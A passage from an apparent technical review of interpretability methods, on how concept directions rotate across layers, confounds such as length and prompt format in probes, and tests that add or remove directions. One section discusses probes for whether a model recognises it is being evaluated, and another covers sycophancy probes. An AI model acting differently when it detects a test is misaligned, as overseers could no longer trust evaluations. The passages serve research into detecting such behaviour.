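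Robertson and colleagues conclude that tests at one fixed layer can make steering look less reliable than it is. Braun's experiments, for example, used only layer 13, so some of the behaviours that resisted steering there might have responded at another layer. But searching over many layers and steering strengths brings back the selection problem, because the best of 50 noisy scores is likely to be somewhat too high. In a fair test, researchers would choose the layer and strength using one set of questions and measure the effect on another.

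Within a single layer, too, the features that correlate most strongly with a behaviour may not be the ones that steer it best. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, ranked sparse autoencoder features by how strongly they correlated with a model's use of information in its prompt, then steered with each one separately. In layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, the feature with the strongest steering effect ranked below several that had little effect.

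## How a direction changes from layer to layer

A concept that is readable at ten layers has one direction per layer, and these directions can differ even if the probes are equally accurate. The differences matter to anyone who uses a vector from one layer at another.

Directions from different layers of a model can be meaningfully compared because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so the layers share one set of coordinates. The activation spaces of two checkpoints, by contrast, may differ by a rotation.

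The comparison is still imperfect because the normalisation step before each part of a layer multiplies the coordinates by learned weights that differ from layer to layer. It also rescales every activation to a standard length, so an unchanged component can have less and less influence as activations grow. The weight matrices also differ between layers, so a direction that strongly affects layer 6 may have little or no effect on layer 25.

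### Two cosines

Let $u_\ell$ be the concept direction that a researcher estimates at layer $\ell$. The adjacent-layer cosine compares neighbouring layers, and the entry-exit cosine compares the first and last layers of a chosen stretch:

$$\text{adjacent}(\ell) = |u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell-1}|, \qquad \text{entry-exit} = |u_{\text{first}} \cdot u_{\text{last}}|$$

Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* defines the rotation at a layer as 1 minus the cosine between the directions at adjacent layers. Each direction is a separate estimate from the same contrast pairs, so "rotation" means only that neighbouring estimates differ, not that a single object is moving.

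Small changes between adjacent layers can add up to a large one. If a direction rotates 15 degrees at each layer, always the same way in the same plane, every adjacent-layer cosine is 0.97, but the entry-exit cosine is 0 after six steps. After twelve steps the direction has reversed and the entry-exit cosine is -1, but taking the absolute value turns this into 1. Henry takes absolute values, arguing that the sign depends only on which class is called positive. But the labels are the same at both layers, so a negative cosine would mean that a steering vector from the first layer points the wrong way at the last.

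### Addition or replacement

A low entry-exit cosine does not show that the model erased the original direction. Suppose that the difference between the class averages has length 1 at the first layer, and that each later layer adds a component of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything already there. After $k$ layers, the difference has length $\sqrt{1+k}$, and its cosine with the original is

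$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}}$$

| Layers added | Length of the difference | Cosine with the first layer | Cosine with the previous layer | Gap along the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 11 | 3.46 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1 |

After 11 layers, the cosine with the original direction is 0.29, an angle of 73 degrees, even though the original component is intact. Every layer adds the same amount, but the vector it adds to keeps getting longer, so each addition turns the direction less. The cosine between adjacent layers therefore rises from 0.71 to 0.96, which can make the direction look as if it is stabilising.

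Suppose instead that the layers gradually replace the original component, so that after 11 layers the difference still has length 1 but has turned 73 degrees. The cosine is again 0.29, but the gap between the classes along the original direction has fallen from 1 to 0.29.

To distinguish the two cases, one can keep the first layer's direction fixed and measure the gap between the class averages along it at every later layer. If $\delta_\ell$ is the difference between the class averages before scaling to length one, the share of the original gap that survives is

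$$R(\ell) = \frac{u_{\text{first}} \cdot \delta_\ell}{u_{\text{first}} \cdot \delta_{\text{first}}} = \frac{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert}{\lVert\delta_{\text{first}}\rVert}\cos(u_{\text{first}}, u_\ell)$$

The cosine here is signed. A value of $R$ near 1 means that the component is still there, a value near 0 means that later layers removed it, and a negative value means that they reversed it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the same projection also works for each layer's output. A layer that removes the component adds a negative amount along $u_{\text{first}}$, so projecting each output separately would show whether one layer removed the component and another restored it.

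Estimating $u_{\text{first}}$ on one set of pairs and measuring the gaps on another prevents sampling noise from inflating the original gap. Even if $R$ is 1, the component may be less useful than before, because the activations or the noise along the old direction have grown. The gap relative to the length of the activation and the AUROC of the old direction at the new layer are therefore worth reporting.

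### Geometric Evolution Maps

In the second version of the paper, from August 2026, Henry measured these cosines for 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, in 29 base models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. This gave 493 combinations of concept and model. Nearly all concepts had 250 contrast pairs, each made of two paragraphs of about 150 to 350 tokens, and Henry took the activation from the last token.

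A "map" is the sequence of mean-difference directions across one concept allocation zone. The cosine between the directions at a zone's entry and exit was 0.285 on average, taken first over a concept's zones and then over the 493 combinations. The zone average was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5 3B, so every model showed a large average change in direction.

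To estimate how much of this could be noise, Henry calculated split-half agreement within a single layer. It averaged 0.970 in seven models, far above the entry-exit cosine of 0.285, but was only 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma 2 2B. These figures come from the peak layers, where the classes are furthest apart, while the entry-exit cosine also depends on the direction at a zone's first layer. Henry did not measure agreement there, and points out that the cosine expected from noise alone may be lower than these figures.

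Suppose the true directions at entry and exit were identical and agreement at exit were 0.970. Under the correction for estimation noise from earlier sections, agreement at entry would have to be as low as about 0.04 to give an average cosine of 0.285. This calculation assumes independent errors. Both directions come from the same pairs, so their errors are probably correlated, and the required agreement would be even lower.

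Entry directions that are almost pure noise would be less surprising at the start of a model than in the middle. The zones cover every layer, so each concept's first zone begins at the model's first layer, and 493 of the 1,091 zones are first zones. At that layer, the last token has had only one attention step to gather information from a long paragraph. Some of the cosines may therefore be low because the concept had no direction yet, not because its direction changed.

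The average cosine also doesn't show whether layers add to a direction or replace it. Judging by the models' depth and the number of zones, a zone averages about 12 or 13 layers, and the invented example reaches a cosine of 0.29 over 12 layers without removing anything. If layers only add perpendicular components, the cosine equals the original length of the difference divided by its final length, so for a cosine of 0.285 the difference must grow to 3.5 times its original length. The published cosines can't be used to check this growth because they use vectors of length one. However, Henry reports an average rotation of 0.295 per layer, compared with about 0.10 in the example, so the estimated directions in these models change much faster from one layer to the next than the example's direction does.

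Wider zones also tend to have lower entry-exit cosines, with a correlation of −0.53 between the cosine and the number of layers spanned. In the invented example, the cosine is 0.50 for a zone of 4 layers and 0.29 for one of 12. Henry therefore warns that a detector with other settings would give a different average for the same models. The average also rises from 0.285 to 0.342 if every zone is weighted equally, instead of every combination of concept and model. The largest rotation at any single layer is almost uncorrelated with zone width (−0.07), which makes it easier to compare across studies. It averaged 0.380, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.62 between adjacent layers.

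Henry calls the direction at a zone's last layer "settled" and compares it with the direction at the next layer. In the 598 zones that had a next layer, the average cosine was 0.828. This corresponds to a turn of 34 degrees in one layer, so "settled" overstates how stable the direction is. The average over all zones was higher, at 0.906, because the other 493 zones had no next layer and the calculation compared the final layer with itself.

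### What the depth-matched control removes

The practical claim behind the maps was that a direction works better once it has stopped rotating. To test this, Henry compared ablating the layers just after the zones, the peak layers, and control layers at a similar depth. Each condition ablated one layer per zone, all at once, and Henry measured how much of the separation between classes remained at the model's final layer. If a zone ended at the final layer, Henry used that layer as the one after the zone. As the previous section reported, the layers just after the zones worked better than the peak layers in 341 of 493 cases, but better than the control layers in only 263, which is close to chance.

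In a subset of 391 cases, the later layers had an average advantage of 7.8 percentage points over the peaks. But they were also closer to the point of measurement, which left the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. That alone could explain the advantage, even if settling had no effect.

The control therefore paired every layer after a zone with another layer at a similar depth, chosen without regard to settling. When Henry excluded four models with known measurement problems, the settled direction did better 61% of the time, by an average of 3.6 points. Only one of eight ways of choosing the models and averaging the results gave a significant difference.

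Henry withdrew the claim after the advantage disappeared in a comparison that used the same number of layers at similar depths on both sides. An earlier control had seemed to support the claim, with 361 wins in 382 cases and an advantage of 41.9 points. But it compared ablation at an average of 2.57 layers with ablation at a single control layer, which matched the depth of only the shallowest of those layers.

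The control rules out the explanation that later ablation works better because the direction has settled, but it does not show that rotation is harmless. In 453 of the 493 cases, at least one control layer lay inside a zone, usually because the last zone ran to the end of the model and left no layer beyond it. The control was then the nearest layer before the end. If directions improve gradually as they settle, two neighbouring layers would benefit almost equally, and this comparison would not detect the improvement.

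Other results suggest that the exact layer matters little. Henry chose the layer on one half of the pairs and ran the ablation on the other. The later layers beat the peaks in 112 of 134 cases, compared with 113 when both steps used the same half, even though the two halves gave the same layer only 55% of the time. When used to classify new examples, mean differences from the two kinds of layer had AUROCs only about 0.006 apart, and the interval for that gap included zero.

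### Risk-taking directions across depth

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied one concept, risk-taking, in more detail. They built steering vectors for it in nine ways and added them to four models with 28 to 34 layers. Some vectors came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a card game, some from the model's own choices in the game, and others from descriptions of a risk-loving or adventurous person. The main aim was to compare the vectors' effects on a model's self-reports with their effects on its behaviour.

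In all four models, the vectors from most of the methods had a cosine of about 0.5 with their own versions two layers away, and nearly the chance level eight layers away. This drop is harder to explain by addition alone than the average in *Geometric Evolution Maps*. Perpendicular additions would have to make the class difference 20 times as long to bring the cosine down to 0.05 within eight layers, so it seems likely that the layers also removed or rewrote part of it. Sampling noise may account for some of the drop. These vectors also all have length one, so their cosines cannot distinguish addition from removal or rewriting.

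The exception was a vector that kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. To build it, the researchers had the model answer as a bold, risk-seeking character and averaged the activations over its answers. Most of the other methods used the last token of the prompt. The stable vector therefore differed in both the texts and the token positions used, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Averaging over many tokens may pick up features, such as tone or word choice, that persist across more layers. How stable a direction is across layers depends on how it is built, so a large change between layers under one method does not show that the concept has no component common to those layers.

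The relations between vectors changed less from layer to layer than the vectors did. Kocielnik and colleagues compared all pairs of methods at each layer. The types of method in a pair explained 60% of the variation in the cosine similarity between their vectors, and adding layer depth as a factor explained another 4.5%. Vectors of the same type became more alike over roughly the first half of the model. At every depth tested, vectors that affected only behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that affected only self-reports.

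Summaries of such results depend on whether cosines are calculated before or after averaging over layers. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated cosines within each layer and then averaged them. Averaging each vector over the layers first, and then comparing the averages, gave values that differed by a factor of about eight. They attribute the difference to averaging vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if two vectors had a cosine of 0.8 at every layer, and vectors from different layers were perpendicular, the two averages would also have a cosine of 0.8. Part of the gap may come from taking absolute values within layers, which prevents positive and negative cosines from cancelling.

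### Steering vectors trained at different layers

Directions can also differ between layers because a different intervention is useful at each one. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors instead of deriving them from contrast pairs. They froze a model, added one vector at one layer, and adjusted it with reinforcement learning until the model solved more mathematics problems. They did this separately for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

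In the Qwen model, the average score on six mathematics tests was 14.3 without a vector and 43.8 after training the whole model. A single vector reached between 35 and 40 at most layers. One explanation for such similar scores would be that an early vector turns into the later ones as it passes through the network. To test this, Sinii and colleagues ran the model with and without the vector from layer $i$ and recorded the change in the activation at a later layer $\ell$:

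$$\Delta_{i\to\ell}(x) = h_\ell(x;\, s_i) - h_\ell(x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the vector trained at layer $i$ and $x$ is the input. They compared this change with its average over all inputs and with $s_\ell$, the vector trained at the later layer $\ell$.

The change that the early vectors caused in later layers was fairly consistent across inputs. In the Qwen model, the cosine between the change on each input and the average change was at least 0.8 one layer later and never fell below 0.3. But the change was almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so the early vectors did not reproduce the later ones.

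Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither performed as well as the original, which suggests that not every direction works equally well at those layers. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering relies on different mechanisms at different layers. However, they tested only two layers, and the constraint may have lowered performance by making training harder.

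The changes became more alike towards the end of the model. At the final layer, the average changes caused by vectors from all earlier layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the vector trained at that layer. Different directions in the middle of the model therefore led to similar changes at its output. The final-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's improvement.

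Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model scored about 21, far below vectors trained at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the low scores to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25.

A smaller example also suggests that a low cosine between vectors from different layers is weak evidence that they have different effects. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to mention hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. They chose a layer separately for each dataset. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from an early layer also worked on the other datasets, although it did not align with the vectors built from them.

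### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate direction at each layer. This needs no additional texts, because one run of the model provides the activations for all layers. It also takes little storage, since the directions for one concept in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions contain only about 131,000 numbers. But each direction needs its own stability check, and choosing among 32 of them brings back the selection problem from the previous section.

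Intervening with all the layers' directions is also more complicated than reading with them. Added vectors remain in the residual stream, so adding a vector of length 1 at each of ten layers produces a total length of 10 if the vectors are identical and √10, or about 3.2, if they are perpendicular, before the layers respond to the change. An early intervention also changes later activations, so they differ from those used to estimate the later directions. Henry found signs of this when ablating several zones at once. This never worked better than ablating the best single zone in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but it did for 13 of 16 concepts in Qwen2.5 7B. Re-estimating each later direction after the earlier interventions might help, but would require running the model again for every layer.

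Using a separate direction for each layer may make steering more effective. Henry describes a pilot experiment on sentiment in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in which one fixed direction had almost no effect in the deepest zone, while separate directions for each layer had the strongest effect. The pilot covered one concept in one model, and nobody independently checked whether the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

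A learned map between layers keeps one direction and translates it. Using ordinary text, the researcher fits a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$h_j \approx A h_i + b$$

for activations at layers $i$ and $j$. A steering vector $v$ from layer $i$ then becomes $Av$ at layer $j$. A plain cosine between layers amounts to assuming that $A$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens, which Henry mentions as an alternative to the logit lens, trains a map of this kind for each layer in order to read the model's next-word predictions from it.

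With 4,096 dimensions, $A$ has about 16.8 million entries, so fitting it takes far more text than estimating a direction. The map can also miss the concept, because fitting minimises the average error over all activations and a concept that accounts for little of their variation has little influence on the result. The map can learn a component that layer $j$ adds if the layer computes it roughly linearly from the same token's earlier activation, but if attention brings the component in from other tokens, that activation may not contain the information. A translated direction therefore needs to be tested against one estimated directly at the new layer.

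Finally, one can train features on several layers together. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, describes the activations at all layers with one shared set of feature strengths:

$$h_\ell \approx b_\ell + \sum_f s_f\, d_{f,\ell}$$

Feature $f$ has one strength $s_f$ for a given token but a separate vector $d_{f,\ell}$ at each layer, so its direction can change between layers while it remains the same feature. The lengths of these vectors also show at which layers the feature is present. A crosscoder requires far more resources than the other remedies. With 16,384 features, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the vectors alone contain about 2.1 billion numbers, and there may still be no feature for the concept of interest. Using one strength for all layers also assumes part of what is being tested, namely that the feature detects the same thing at layer 5 and layer 25. If the model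 replaced one cue with another that usually occurs alongside it, the crosscoder could merge the two into one feature. Separating them would require texts that contain only one of the cues.

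## Whether the direction tracks the concept and whether the model uses it

A direction can be stable, hold across contexts and peak at a particular layer, and still represent something other than the concept it is named after. For example, if pleased messages are longer than annoyed ones in every dataset, a direction named "pleased" could represent message length and still pass all three tests.

### A sentiment direction that measured length

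Said and colleagues found a direction that passed the stability test for this reason. They built a length direction from the same pairs they used for sentiment. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which largely cancels sentiment because every pair contains one pleased and one annoyed message. They then took the difference between pairs with above-median and below-median word counts. The absolute cosine between this direction and the sentiment direction measures their overlap.

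For AfroLlama in Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens, agreement on the ten selection topics peaked at 0.943, at layer 2, which is higher than any final-token figure for English. But the overlap with length was 0.997, so the supposed sentiment direction was only about 4 degrees from the length direction.

Averaging over tokens may explain this, though the experiment did not test it. In many models, the first token's activation has a much larger norm than those of other tokens. If its norm is 1,000, it contributes 100 to the average of a ten-token message and 91 to that of an eleven-token message, so one extra token could change the average more than a difference in sentiment does.

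Said and colleagues accepted only layers with an overlap below 0.15, and no layer qualified in this case. When they tried four limits from 0.10 to 0.25, which layer was chosen, or whether any layer qualified, changed in 8 of 24 combinations of model, language and token choice.

Length can influence the sentiment scores even when the sentiment and length directions overlap little. Suppose the two classes are 1 apart along the sentiment direction, and differences in length spread the activations along the length direction with a standard deviation of 10. If the cosine between the directions is 0.15, length alone gives the sentiment scores a standard deviation of 1.5, which is more than the gap between the classes. The correlation between scores and length is therefore worth checking as well as the cosine.

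### Controls for confounds

A confound is a property that accompanies the concept in the data, as length did here. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from limited contrast data can pick up such properties even if the model represents the concept linearly.

Matched pairs hold a confound constant. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs a question about whether one event causes another with a question about whether the second causes the first, so the two contain almost the same words. Both questions in a pair stay in the same data split, so the test questions are about events that were not in the probe's training data.

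Matching only covers properties that the researcher thinks of. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, every sycophantic reply agrees with a false claim, but 29% of the other training replies agree with a true one. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above 71% of the others and tie with the remaining 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. Their best probe scored well above this on familiar examples (0.976), but only 0.879 on maths questions. If the maths questions have a similar mix of replies, detecting agreement could account for most of the maths score. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test whether the probes can distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

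A researcher who can measure a confound can also subtract what it predicts. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, did this for a model trained on strings of symbols that describe molecules. They predicted each chemical property $y$ from a set $C$ of features of the string, such as its length, and tested whether a probe could predict the remainder:

$$y_{\text{res}} = y - \hat y(C)$$

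If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information beyond the measured confounds. Failure is harder to interpret because larger molecules need longer strings, so subtracting what length predicts also removes real information about any property that depends on size.

Shuffling labels is a common control, but an ordinary shuffle does not detect confounds. It breaks the labels' link with message length as well as with sentiment, so a probe that uses only length also falls to chance on shuffled labels and seems to pass. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes the vectors of individual tokens, instead shuffles labels among tokens of similar frequency and length. Shuffling labels among messages of similar length would likewise preserve the link with length. If 80% of long messages and 20% of short ones are pleased, and there are equally many of each, a probe that uses only length gets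 80% right with real or shuffled labels. An accuracy of 95% on the real labels would then show that the probe also uses something else. The number of shuffles matters too, since with 20 the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The most direct control is to test the probe on inputs where either the concept or the confound is present without the other. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is being tested or helping a real user. Test prompts usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and a probe could detect that format instead, so Devbunova varied purpose and format separately. She trained one probe only on tests in benchmark format and user requests in casual format, and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table gives the percentage of prompts that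 each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Purpose and format | Probe trained on two combinations | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User request, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe detected format. Prompt length cannot explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Rewriting user requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

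The second probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested. Devbunova tested this probe on new examples of the four kinds used to train it, whereas the first probe was tested on two kinds that were not in its training data. The casual "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and the user requests came from a collection of chatbot conversations, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the source of the text. Trying it on a fifth source would help to show whether it detects testing or only the source.

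### Detecting, adding and removing

A model may not use a direction even if it tracks the right concept. Detection shows that activations contain information about the concept. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the associated behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour.

Removal requires a decision about what counts as "none" of the concept. Directional ablation sets the score along the direction to zero, but zero may be an unusual value. In the invented reviews, positive examples average 7.8 along (0.8, 0.6), negative ones average 2.8 and the lowest score is 1.4. A score of zero would therefore make every review look more negative than any real one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a centred version, where $\mu$ is an average activation:

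$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot \hat d\,\big)\,\hat d$$

This gives every review the average score of 5.3, halfway between the classes.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows a successful addition test with a removal test. The behaviour studied was a divergent way of responding, which the paper calls derailing, in an 80-layer model. Removing a direction derived from one half of the data reduced derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 answers, and removing one derived from the other half reduced it from 23 to 5 of 50. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but not the behaviour.

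The direction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the behaviour. The evidence comes from repeated answers to one test item, so it does not show how far the result generalises. It also does not show which layers produce the behaviour, because the direction came from layer 40 but was ablated at all 80 layers to stop later layers from restoring it.

The best direction for detecting a concept often differs from the best one for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between a regularised discriminant and the mean difference. A stronger push can look better because it disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Across three models, two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) and ten layers, steering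 favoured directions closer to the mean difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations. This fits the earlier covariance example, where subtracting correlated noise helped only detection.

The mean difference is not always a good steering vector. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and events. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Yet adding the mean difference, which should have made the model more cautious, led to fewer refusals and more invented answers. Similarly, *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective one to ablate.

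The result of an addition test also depends on what counts as behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio asked a steered model whether a conversation was high-stakes, and separately had another model rate the steered model's replies. The steering changed how the model described a conversation much more than how it replied in one. On real conversations, the strongest mean-difference steering moved the model's answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

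### Why removal can fail and addition can mislead

A model may use a direction even if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the model may have a second copy of the information. Suppose that it recommends a product if either of two perpendicular components signals praise. Removing one component changes nothing, but removing both stops the recommendation. Later layers may also rebuild a component that was ablated at an earlier layer.

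Estimation error has a similar effect. If the estimated direction has a cosine of $c$ with the true one, ablating it removes a fraction $c^2$ of the component along the true direction. Some of the moral directions that passed the bootstrap threshold could have a cosine of 0.66, in which case ablation would remove 44% of that component and leave 56%.

A confound can make addition succeed and removal fail for the same direction. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept, the second represents prompt length, and the estimated direction is proportional to (1, 3). Adding a vector of norm 10 along this direction raises the concept coordinate by 3.2, which may be enough to change the answer. But if a prompt has the concept and is of ordinary length, ablating the direction turns (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the concept component.

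Conversely, adding a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Ordinary activations may have no component along the direction, even though later weights would turn such a component into a particular word. Adding the direction would then produce the word, but removing it would have no effect.

Galeone and colleagues built a direction for output format by subtracting the output layer's weights for the marker that starts a code block from its weights for an opening brace. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25, near the end of the model, removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did. The direction also distinguished the two formats. But adding the output weights for a brace makes a brace more likely almost by construction, so the addition test alone gives little evidence about how the model normally chooses a format.

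### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain mathematically why adding a direction may have little effect. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by $\sum_y r_y p_y$, the total probability of next tokens associated with it. Here $p_y$ is the probability of token $y$, and $r_y$ is 1 if $y$ is associated with the concept and 0 otherwise.

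Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation $h$ changes the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible next tokens. The changes are approximately $u = J_h v$, where the matrix $J_h$ contains the slope of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then changes each probability by about

$$\Delta p_y \approx p_y\,(u_y - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

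A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives a covariance, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\sum_y r_y\,\Delta p_y \approx \operatorname{Cov}_p(r,u) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\operatorname{Corr}_p(r, J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

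Capacity measures how much the vector changes the logits relative to one another. A vector that raises every logit by the same amount has zero capacity, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

If the concept's tokens already have total probability $P$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. It is highest, at 0.5, when $P$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.1 when $P$ is 0.01 and to 0.01 when $P$ is 0.0001. It is also low when the tokens are nearly certain, because there is little probability left to gain.

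Alignment measures whether the vector favours the concept's tokens over others. A negative value means that it makes the concept less likely.

Suppose the next word is "good" with probability 0.2, "bad" with probability 0.3 and "long" with probability 0.5, and the concept's only token is "good". Adding a vector raises the logit of "good" by 1, lowers that of "bad" by 1 and leaves "long" unchanged. The capacity is 0.7, the responsiveness 0.4 and the alignment 0.79. Their product is 0.22, so adding a tenth of the vector should raise the probability of "good" by about 0.022. The exact increase is 0.023.

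### What the experiments found

Shafran and Geva tested this account in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, a language model completed each of 304 sentence openings twice, once expressing the concept and once neutrally. They computed mean-difference and probe directions from these texts at five depths in each model.

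Capacity was concentrated in few directions. The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 to 47, about 1% of the dimensions. This number summarises how unevenly the model's sensitivity is spread, and directions beyond that number can still matter. For example, if one direction has a sensitivity of 10 and 1,000 others have 0.01 each, the effective number is 4, even though the 1,000 weak directions account for half of the total sensitivity.

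Mean-difference directions had 90.4% more capacity than random ones, and probe directions had 37.6% more. These figures imply that mean differences have 38% more capacity than probes, but Shafran and Geva report 26.4%, so the size of that gap is uncertain. A concept direction may steer better than a random vector of the same length simply because it has greater capacity, so a direction for an unrelated concept, computed in the same way, is a stricter control.

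They tested responsiveness by measuring which tokens gain probability when steering leaves the text fluent. About 94.5% of the increase went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%, and the pattern was similar for random directions. The 2.5% cutoff is fairly loose. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% includes about 3,200 tokens, many of them very unlikely.

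Shafran and Geva studied alignment by calculating the direction that would best promote a concept in each of several neutral contexts. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2, even in later layers. When they moved a direction to another context, its alignment was less than 10% of that of the new context's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

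A fixed direction could still be useful. Each of these directions suits a single context, so poor transfer is unsurprising. If the best directions for different contexts have a pairwise cosine of 0.2, the earlier formula gives the average of many such directions a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them. The average could therefore work moderately well in every context.

They then added mean-difference directions to activations from 16,000 web texts and compared cases in which each factor was in the top or bottom quarter. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, much as Lampinen and colleagues' "yes" direction reversed its effect after the chakras conversation. Part of this result follows from the formula, since a product shrinks when any factor shrinks. The experiment mainly shows that the approximation still describes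 the effects of real interventions.

In a more demanding test, Shafran and Geva used the formula to choose which quarter of the token positions to steer at each step of writing a text. Choosing the positions with the highest predicted effect gave better results than choosing at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average, so the predictions were useful beyond a single next word.

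### Causal probes

An ordinary probe can put weight on directions that help it classify but hardly affect the model's output. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", which can use only directions with high capacity. To find these, they averaged the model's sensitivity over many activations and outputs and kept the 128 directions with the highest average. They then trained a logistic probe within those directions.

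The median steering score, which combines ratings of how clearly the text expresses the concept and how fluent it is, improved by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the unrestricted probes had learned therefore helped detection slightly but made the vector worse for steering. But mean differences take much less compute and often steered about as well as causal probes, so causal probes are mainly useful when one direction is needed for both detection and steering.

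Billa's logit-lens measure is a simpler predictor of steering success. Across 24 groups of concepts, its highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. The measure skips the remaining layers, so it takes less compute but cannot account for how those layers transform a vector.

### What this implies for the location of a concept

If a direction's effect depends on context, a steering test cannot establish that a concept is generally located at one layer. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at different tokens and calculated its effect on the final prediction. The last token had greater capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green", so the predicted effect was 3.2 times larger at the earlier word. A search over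 layers at the last token alone would miss this larger effect.

A layer can also appear unimportant because the test prompts make the concept's words very unlikely. Steering at any layer then has little effect on the final prediction. Researchers who make causal claims about location should therefore report the prompts, the token position and the measured output as well as the layer.

The first-order analysis extrapolates from the slope at one activation, so it becomes unreliable for large interventions. In the example with "good", "bad" and "long", adding five times the vector gives a predicted increase of 1.10, which is impossible for a probability. Shafran and Geva extend the formula to later tokens by adding up the effects, but they keep the intervening text fixed, so the extended formula leaves out cases where steering changes one word and that word then changes the rest of the answer.

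The list of concept tokens is also crude. It includes every token that appeared in the positive completions but never in the neutral ones, so a sentence about trust that mentions a bridge could add "bridge" to the list. The measure works less well for concepts such as truth, which have no characteristic vocabulary.

Shafran and Geva only added vectors, so their results do not show when removal works. Slopes can be misleading about the effect of removal. If either of two copies of a component is enough to produce an answer, a small change to one has little effect while the other is present. Both copies would have low capacity, even though removing both would change the answer.

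### A combined protocol

The cheaper tests come first, because a failure there can make the later results uninterpretable.

1. Divide the data by topic, author or template into separate parts for estimating the direction, choosing the layer and testing.
2. Measure split-half agreement and compare it with the value for shuffled labels.
3. List likely confounds and measure their overlap with the direction. Test detection on examples in which the concept and the confounds occur separately.
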